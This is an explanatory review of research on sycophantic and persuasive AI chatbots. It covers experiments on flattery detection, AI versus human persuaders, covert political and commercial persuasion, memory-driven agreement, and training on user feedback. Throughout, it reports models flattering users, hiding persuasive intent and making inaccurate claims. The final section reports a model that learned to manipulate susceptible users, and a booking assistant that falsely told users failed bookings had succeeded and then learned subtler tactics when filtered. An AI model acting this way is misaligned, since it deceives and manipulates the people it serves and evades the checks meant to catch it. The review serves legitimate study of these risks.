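Short conversations with validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Rathje and colleagues attributed the change in views to the one-sided facts, and attributed people's enjoyment to the validation. If that is right, a flattering AI could leave out most of its compliments, which are the most obvious signs of flattery, and still change people's minds by choosing which facts to mention.

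### Compliments that give agreement away

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested compliments and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions then adapted to that opinion, stressing only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, while the other two went on presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version praised the participant and the other kept a neutral tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a seven-point scale:

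| | Kept presenting both sides | Adapted to the participant's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

The complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic to participants when it also agreed with them, and this lowered their trust in it. But agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasing signal but start to suspect an ulterior motive when several occur together.

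This experiment gives better evidence than the others that people rely on cues a more careful flatterer would avoid. The version of the chatbot that seemed most authentic had stopped giving a balanced view and told participants only what supported their own opinion. The differences are small, though, and the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.033).

Participants hardly noticed the adaptation itself, even though Sun and Wang had made the contrast between the versions as strong as they could. When asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match their own, participants gave the adaptive versions 4.58 out of 7 and the others 4.01.

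People may lose trust faster when sycophancy leads to errors they can check. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 participants, people whose chatbot endorsed factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards. Trust rose in the group whose chatbot did not endorse errors. A flattering chatbot has fewer chances to make errors that people can check when the topic is self-driving cars or family quarrels.

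### Why ratings are not a detection test

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic persona had instructions to be supportive and criticise gently, and the strongly sycophantic one had instructions to agree even if that meant getting the facts wrong. The baseline persona had no special instructions.

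In automated tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended with the correct answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, the mildly sycophantic persona 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk to one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Participants rated the objective persona 3.7 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective persona than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. Neither sycophantic persona's ratings differed significantly from the baseline's, but with only about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed small differences.

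In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after getting feedback from one of the personas. Their writing improved slightly in every group, and the final quality did not differ significantly between personas.

Participants may have noticed even extreme sycophancy and liked it anyway, as OpenAI's trial users may have done, so high ratings don't show that they failed to detect it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which flattery from computers pleased people who knew it was insincere. Low ratings are just as ambiguous. Participants may have thought the objective persona honest but disliked being contradicted, or they may have disliked its tone, which Naveed and Fain did not vary separately from its willingness to disagree.

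Each participant also talked to only one persona, so they could not compare its answers with another's. Because participants discussed opinions, they would rarely have seen the strongly sycophantic persona abandon a correct answer, which was its most obvious fault in the automated tests.

### Advice that weakened people's first leanings

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from what they already favoured across a wide range of decisions. One might expect the reverse if people cannot detect flattery. They gave 1,510 American adults 10 tasks each from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill and investing in a fund.

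Participants read each task and said which way they were leaning. They then decided on some tasks without help, and on others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot usually learned their leaning from their opening message. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions, and the rest were also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. With the extra instruction, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%.

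Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions. If a chatbot pushes people further the way they already lean, the gap between the two groups should widen. Measured in standard deviations, the gaps were roughly:

- 1.03 without a chatbot
- 1.03 − 0.22 = 0.81 after talking to the ordinary chatbot
- 1.03 − 0.03 = 1.00 after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot

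The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap, while the more sycophantic one had no reliable effect compared with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers in the field whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a chatbot like the ordinary one would widen the gap.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. A participant who is leaning towards giving money away has probably already thought of the reasons for doing so, and may therefore learn more from three opposing considerations than from five supporting ones. Participants also made smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which fits this explanation.

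Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people may know how to "decode" sycophancy, as an employer discounts excellent grades from a school that gives everyone an A. People who did this would be discounting a chatbot's praise in general, without detecting which praise was insincere.

The data give only limited support to this idea. Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the chatbot much as the others did. The more sycophantic chatbot also left people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, although it seems to have improved their accuracy less. Someone who fully allowed for the flattery should have become less certain, because the chatbot gave them fewer opposing considerations.

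Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny for such a large change in the chatbot's behaviour, so most people probably either didn't notice the change or didn't mind it.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them raised more points for what the user was leaning toward than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, so the ordinary chatbot was not unusually restrained.

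### How both findings can be true

Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. This alone could account for much of the difference between their results. In the live chats about real conflicts, participants' average belief that they were in the right was about 5.2 out of 7 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. Nobody measured what it would have been without a chat, so the approval may have made people more confident, the disapproval may have made them doubt themselves, or both.

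Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap they measured still matters, because someone who gets approval from an AI may miss a warning that a franker adviser would have given. But the gap does not show that a flattering chatbot leaves people worse off than no advice.

The chatbots also differed in how often they presented the other side. About 38% of the points raised by Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot went against the participant's leaning. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, fewer than 10% of the sycophantic model's messages mentioned how the other person might see things. An AI that is told only one side of a quarrel can offer little new information unless it raises the other side.

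People probably care more about being in the right in a quarrel than about guessing a company's earnings accurately. Chan and Sengupta's work on flattery suggests that praise should be more tempting when it protects someone's opinion of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to people's identity or self-image. The bakery plan resembles both the earnings guess and the quarrel, because the accounts contain facts that could change the owner's mind, but the owner also longs to open the shop.

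The appeal of agreement seems to level off at about the amount that companies already supply. This would explain why Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred approval to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's did not want more sycophancy than an ordinary chatbot offers. Naveed and Fain found both patterns in one study. People liked the baseline persona better than the objective one, but did not like the sycophantic personas any better than the baseline.

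A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared a sycophantic AI with a more neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. Both were given the same instructions on tone. The five studies had 3,075 participants, and one lasted three weeks. The researchers report that the sycophantic AI gave people emotional support straight away but, over time, made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. So a sycophantic AI may do some harm to relationships even when it is compared with a neutral AI rather than a disapproving one.

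### Asking people whether two chatbots differed

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing detection. They asked 24 students, all novices in machine learning, to repair two faulty programs with the help of two chatbots. When a student had the wrong idea about a fault, one chatbot endorsed it and the other corrected it. The chatbots were otherwise similar, including in tone.

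The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot and spent more time following unhelpful advice, but rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. The researchers then asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots, without hinting that there were any. Seven students described something related to sycophancy, five mentioned other differences such as formatting, and twelve noticed nothing.

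Seven out of 24 is 29%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. These students also had an advantage over most users because they had just used a sycophantic chatbot and a franker one for similar work.

Half of the students had described real chatbots that contradicted themselves to agree with the user, so they knew about the problem in general. One said that agreement from a chatbot made them skeptical of its answers. But the same student blamed their poor results with the sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions. Users who explain bad advice this way have no reason to suspect the chatbot that flattered them.

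Bo and colleagues did not include a group who used the same chatbot twice. Some people in such a group might also have said that one chatbot was more agreeable, so it is hard to say how much of the 29% reflects real detection. The students may have done worse than people who knew what to look for would have.

### A direct test of detection

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers tell people that some assistants flatter and ask which ones do. Such an experiment would need a reliable way to establish which assistants are insincere. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how this could be done in *ELEPHANT*, a set of tests for sycophancy in language models. They wrote up 1,591 conflicts from both sides and gave each version to a model separately. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

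Researchers could use the same idea to build the assistants. For the sincere assistant, they would remove every sign of what a participant hoped to hear from the participant's plan, and a model would then judge it. A second model would put that verdict into words suited to the participant. For the flattering assistant, the participant's hopes would influence the verdict as well as the wording. The researchers would match the two assistants for warmth, length and amount of criticism, so that participants couldn't tell them apart just by counting compliments.

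Participants would bring their own plans, since people observing flattery may be more suspicious of it than the people being flattered. Some plans would need serious faults, because the honest and flattering assistants will both approve a good plan if its owner hopes for approval. They may use the same words, and no one could tell from a single reply which assistant was which.

Each participant would talk to several assistants, knowing that about half of them flatter, and earn money for each one they identified correctly. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose participants identify 60 of 100 flattering assistants as flatterers, but also 50 of 100 sincere ones, so they are right 55% of the time. If a stronger warning raises these figures to 80 and 70, participants catch more flatterers but are still right 55% of the time.

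If people detect flattery about as well as they detect lies, they will be right about 54% of the time. The experiment would need roughly 1,200 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing.

Researchers could vary the flatterer's skill to find out whether detection depends on its mistakes. One version might praise as lavishly as GPT-4o did in April 2025, and another might be an ordinary commercial model. Developers could train a third on the judgments of earlier participants, penalising it whenever someone identified it as a flatterer. If people easily caught the lavish version but did no better than chance with the trained one, this would be strong evidence that they had been relying on mistakes. The trained version would still fall short of superhuman social skill, but the trend across the three would give some indication of whether people could detect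 a flatterer that had it.

Some participants could also be allowed to open a new conversation and present the same plan as if they hoped for the opposite verdict. If they detected flattery much better than people limited to one conversation, users would have a practical defence. Another group should not be warned about flattery until afterwards, since ordinary users rarely look out for it. At least part of the experiment should run for months, because a one-afternoon test would miss any sycophancy that grows as an assistant stores more information about its user.

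The researchers should also record whether participants follow the advice, since people who recognize a flatterer may still do what it recommends, as the department store's shoppers did.

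## Tests of how persuasive language models are

Researchers have measured how well language models change people's minds far more thoroughly than how well they flatter. In text conversations, the best models are now more persuasive than expert humans. A system that can out-argue a champion debater might also be able to flatter people without their noticing, but that depends on why the models are so persuasive and on how much arguing with someone has in common with pleasing them.

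### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest contest between AI and skilled humans, four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers assigned the AI or human at random and did not tell participants which they had. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

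The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised on real participants and competed for bonuses of £1,000. Another group was 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

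In the first two experiments, the AI moved people's views about 14 points more than the control conversation did, and 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The researchers estimated that no individual human in those experiments was more persuasive than the AI. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved people's views by 6.9 points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

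In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but more of its lead came from donors giving larger amounts.

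These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

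AI has only recently become more persuasive than people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was about as persuasive as humans on average. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports survey experiments with 19,145 people in which seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

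All the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a family doctor might still be more persuasive than the AI, because people already trust them.

### Why the models win

The AI could write much more than any human opponent, and much faster. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI in some conversations to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. They also gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments.

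| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how much people changed their views. Both results are consistent with factual claims making persuaders more effective, but the restriction also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies, so it does not prove that the claims caused the difference.

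An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), came to a similar conclusion by testing 19 language models on 707 political issues. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that more than 42,000 people took part and that their views moved by around 10 points out of 100 on average. Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points.

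Training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect, raising its persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, a second model predicted how persuasive each of several possible replies would be, and the participant received the reply with the highest score. Instructions also affected persuasiveness, and the most effective one was to fill replies with facts and evidence. Telling the model to use stories or appeal to the listener's values worked less well.

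The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to pack in information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with about 78% under the other instructions. A model that needs many claims may run out of good ones and start to use weak or invented ones. Accuracy doesn't have to fall, since some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders.

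On this evidence, the models do not win because they understand people unusually well. Most of their human opponents said they had relied more on stories, shared values or attentive questions than on facts, and the AI beat these opponents by about the same margin as the rest. The AI may also have had social skill, because participants in the donation experiment rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But most of its lead over the debaters disappeared when it had to type the way they did.

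A flatterer could still use many facts, for example by giving the bakery's owner a dozen true reasons to open the second shop but not mentioning the rent.

### Whether people noticed false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up", which comes closer to testing detection. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

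In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could change beliefs substantially in both directions. People whose model promoted the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than people whose model debunked it did, and came away trusting AI more.

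People who miss an invented statistic, which anyone can look up, are unlikely to notice that a fair-sounding verdict on their business plan would have been different if they had hoped for the opposite, though the two failures differ. Someone who knows nothing about housing policy cannot recognise a wrong figure about it, whereas a bakery's owner knows the business well. Costello and colleagues also found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory, so people could recover from a falsehood they had missed at the time.

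### Arguments tailored to the listener

A flatterer with superhuman social skill would presumably rely on tailoring its flattery to each person, so it matters whether tailored arguments work better than general ones. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024; revised journal version 2025). In the study, 820 people debated set topics online with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

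When GPT-4 had personal details about a participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than in a debate between two people. Without the details, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. If a participant had a 50% chance of reaching a certain level of agreement after debating a person, the chance would be about 65% with personalised GPT-4 and 55% with ordinary GPT-4. Human debaters who received the same details did not become reliably more persuasive.

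Larger studies have found much smaller effects from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, personalising the model's arguments added about 0.4 points on the 100-point scale, or roughly 4% of the average effect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of persuasive AI and found that messages customised to the individual were not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

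Differences in design could explain the gap. The 81.7% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with a human, so it includes whatever advantage GPT-4 had without personal details. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.817 ÷ 1.213) suggests that the details themselves raised the odds by about 50%. That is still large but uncertain, because each version of GPT-4 took part in only about 150 debates. The 2025 study compared personalised models directly with unpersonalised ones in tens of thousands of conversations, so its estimate is much more precise.

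The experiments also differed in how personalisation could help. In a short, structured debate, knowing someone's politics may help a model choose which of a few arguments to use. A model that has time to make dozens of factual claims will probably include the ones that matter to that person anyway. Every model in a live conversation also adapts somewhat to what the person writes, so the 2025 study measured the value of extra information about people beyond what the model picked up as they talked. According to Simon, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message, though Argyle and colleagues found little benefit from interaction.

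A flatterer needs different information about a person than someone trying to persuade them with arguments. Knowing a person's age and voting record may do little to show which facts about housing will persuade them, but a flatterer who reads even one sentence about how long they have dreamed of opening a second bakery can tell that they want to hear it is a good idea. The small gains from personalising arguments are therefore weak evidence against the claim that tailored praise is powerful. They do count against the broader idea that any AI with enough personal data can find words that nobody can resist.

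### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In most persuasion experiments, the persuader openly argues a case. The imagined flatterer is subtler and works over a longer time, which people often assume would make its influence stronger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

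Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

This is strong evidence against the assumption that subtle influence must add up to a large effect. It is less clear whether the covert arguments were weak or just rare, since people seldom ask a chatbot about a particular economic policy. If one participant in 20 had a covert conversation as effective as the open one and the others never raised the subject, the average effect would be about 1 point (21 ÷ 20). The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

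The small effect does not show whether participants noticed what the chatbot was doing. People who recognised the slant and dismissed it would barely have changed their views, and the same is true of people who never encountered it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This limits flattery less, because most requests for feedback on an essay, a plan or a quarrel give an assistant a chance to approve, even if the user never mentions tax policy. Users who enjoy the approval may also return for more.

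### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both how much AI models influenced people's choices and whether people noticed. They had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", and they told some models to hide their attempts to persuade. Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured.

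The table shows the average detection score. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What the chatbot did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Promoted them, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
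| Promoted them while hiding its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Since a fifth of the books were sponsored, people choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time. Ordinary promotion added 41 percentage points to that rate, and hidden promotion added 21. Hiding the promotion cut both the chatbot's influence and the rate of detection by about half. A flatterer faces the same kind of trade-off, because restrained praise is more believable than lavish praise but less pleasing. A more capable system might lose less influence by being subtle than these models did.

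Only 14.6% of participants in the hidden condition reported any bias, and even that may overstate how many noticed the hidden promotion. The published figures imply that about 10% of participants reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally and only changed the order. So the hidden promotion may have made only about five more people in every hundred suspicious.

However, participants had little reason to care, because they were choosing a free book and a sponsored one could suit them as well as any other. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who preferred their chosen book to a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced active promotion. People might ask more questions when the choice matters more, such as when choosing a lease.

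This experiment is still closer to flattery than the political ones, because the chatbot had no opposing view to overcome and presented advice that served somebody else as if it suited the user. The researchers produced the hidden version by instructing commercial models, without special training, and few people detected it in a single session.

### When people know the persuader's motive

A label and a warning roughly doubled the detection score for the promoted books but did not significantly reduce how many people chose them. Many participants thus knew enough to discount the promotion because of its motive, but made little use of that knowledge.

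*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of them strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants were told that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive were significantly less effective.

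Warnings can work in other circumstances. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive.

The difference may have arisen because the political warning described the chatbot as an opponent, while the bank's interest was ordinary and easy to forget when comparing two funds. A warning that an assistant tries to please its users would probably work more like the bank's disclosure, because the motive it reveals sounds friendly.

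### Why flattery is a different skill

Persuasion experiments score a model by how far it moves people from their original view. A flatterer may not move them at all. Suppose the bakery's owner starts out 80% sure of opening the second shop, and would be 82% sure after a flattering reply but only 40% sure after a frank one. A persuasion experiment would score the flatterer at 2 points. The harm is the 42-point gap between the two replies, which the experiment would measure only if it included a frank adviser for comparison.

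Models that support people's existing views score poorly on tests of persuasion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which chatbots that supported a voter's own candidate had little effect. Chatbots that favoured the opponent moved Kamala Harris's voters almost four points towards Donald Trump, and Trump's voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, models told to strengthen people's views failed to do so, while models told to weaken them made people less confident for up to 21 days.

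Rathje and colleagues found the opposite, that chatbots that validated users made their political views more extreme and more certain. The studies differed in their topics and measures, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. People who already hold a firm view also have little room to become more certain.

Flattery also meets less resistance than argument. When someone disagrees with us, we tend to look for a reply, which gives us some protection. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against people's opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Someone who hears that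 their own plan is sound has even less reason to argue, so a flatterer may need less skill than a persuader to be believed.

The flatterer's task is harder in another respect, because flattery depends more on the listener's trust in the speaker. A debater can be obviously partisan and still win, since the listener can judge the arguments without trusting the person making them. Simon makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A flatterer may have to keep the listener's trust for years, but most persuasion experiments end after a few minutes, so they don't test whether a model can do this.

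Skill at one kind of influence may not predict skill at another, even one that seems closely related. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of AI conversations on people's attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour. If a model's success at changing people's opinions does not predict its success at getting them to act, it is also a poor guide to how sincere the model's praise would seem.

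The persuasion research shows that developers can train a model to have a particular effect on people once they can measure that effect. To train a model to seem sincere in this way, they would need records of which compliments users believed. These would be harder to collect than attitude ratings, because users seldom say whether they believe a compliment.

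## Assistants that adapt their agreement to each user

Tailoring flattery to someone requires knowing something about them, and many AI assistants now keep notes on their users. These notes save users from repeating themselves, but they can also record what a person believes and hopes for. Several models agree with users more when they have such notes. Only part of the increase depends on who the user is, and nobody has shown that an existing assistant works out how much praise a particular person will believe and limits its praise to that amount.

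### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges send their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. Each student sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then tested whether giving these conversations to several models changed the models' answers to new questions.

One measure was agreement sycophancy, or excessive approval of the user. The researchers took ten quarrels from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used, again choosing only cases where the forum had blamed the writer. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

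Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile (a summary of the student extracted from those conversations). The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without background, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model had background.

| Model | No background | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
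| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user about 75% of the time. The profile only summarised the full conversations, so it can't have contained more information about the user than they did. But it came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the information.

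Two other results suggest that much of the increase did not come from tailoring. In the two models where the researchers checked, understanding the student's personality better made no significant difference to agreement. And Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after conversations that contained nothing about any user. This resembles the general agreeableness of the April 2025 update more than flattery tailored to each listener.

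The other measure, perspective sycophancy, was closer to measuring how much a model tailors its agreement to each user. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's views. A model can do this without praising them, for example by choosing to describe a tax policy they would support. Two models each explained policies on topics such as immigration and healthcare, with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views.

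Having the conversations made no significant difference by itself. Mirroring increased only when the model could infer the student's politics correctly. A model that inferred them very accurately scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than one that could infer nothing. The students whose politics a model could infer had probably talked about politics more, so they may have differed in other ways too.

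### Whether the profile has to fit the user

A larger test separates the effect of having any user profile from the effect of having the correct one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented users, designed to draw undeserved agreement. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

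Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Another user's profile hardly changed the rate, so the increase depended on the match between profile and message, as one would expect from tailoring. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a developer's choices seem to matter a great deal.

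The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Without any profile, they did so for 34% of these users' messages, compared with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement. The messages in the two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, but it suggests that the models criticize people less when they seem not to want criticism.

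### From a stored fact to an agreeable reply

Suppose the bakery's owner tells an assistant in March that a second shop has been a dream since childhood. The memory system, a program that works alongside the model, stores a note of this. In June the owner uploads the accounts and asks for an opinion. The system retrieves the note and puts it before the question, so the model reads it along with the accounts. The model can easily infer from the note which answer the owner wants. If training has made the model more likely to write replies that fit a user's hopes, it will tend to write one here. The owner may then press thumbs-up, and the developer may use that rating to train the next version.

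Distortion can begin when the system selects what to store. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken opinion, then asked models a related question with an agreed answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only the notes made by Mem0, a commercial memory system. The notes tended to keep the user's opinion and leave out the assistant's correction.

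When the simulated user had admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell sharply. Memory also led many models to replace a wrong answer with the user's correct one. So the models were following the stored opinion whether it was right or wrong, which may not have required any tendency to please.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this explanation more directly. They gave four recent models factual questions along with a user's false belief, telling each model in one condition that the user would see its answer and in the other that only an independent grader would. The false belief swayed the models about equally in both conditions, and a claim from a seemingly reliable source swayed them more than the user's did. On this account, a model defers to users on facts because it gives their statements too much weight as evidence.

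The test may understate how much the models adapt their answers to please users, because Shapira and colleagues told them in both conditions that only correctness would count. It also covers users' beliefs but not their hopes. An experienced baker's belief that a plan will work is some evidence that it will, but the baker's wanting a second shop is not.

In its account of the April 2025 update, which Willison quotes, OpenAI wrote that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

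### Training on users' reactions

Developers could also produce tailored flattery unintentionally by training a model on its users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. Most rewarded good advice, but a few rewarded the model for encouraging choices that would harm them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from the text it was given about them. It encouraged their harmful choices and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

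Standard tests for sycophancy did not reveal the change. A model that flattered only those 2% would do so in about 2 of every 100 conversations with randomly chosen users, and never in a test that didn't include the traits that triggered the flattery.

Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in one, a booking assistant stopped telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and learned a subtler tactic, talking them out of booking. This supports the worry that training against obvious flattery could leave a less obvious kind behind. But the users were simulated, the models were small by today's standards, and the researchers had designed the feedback to be exploitable.

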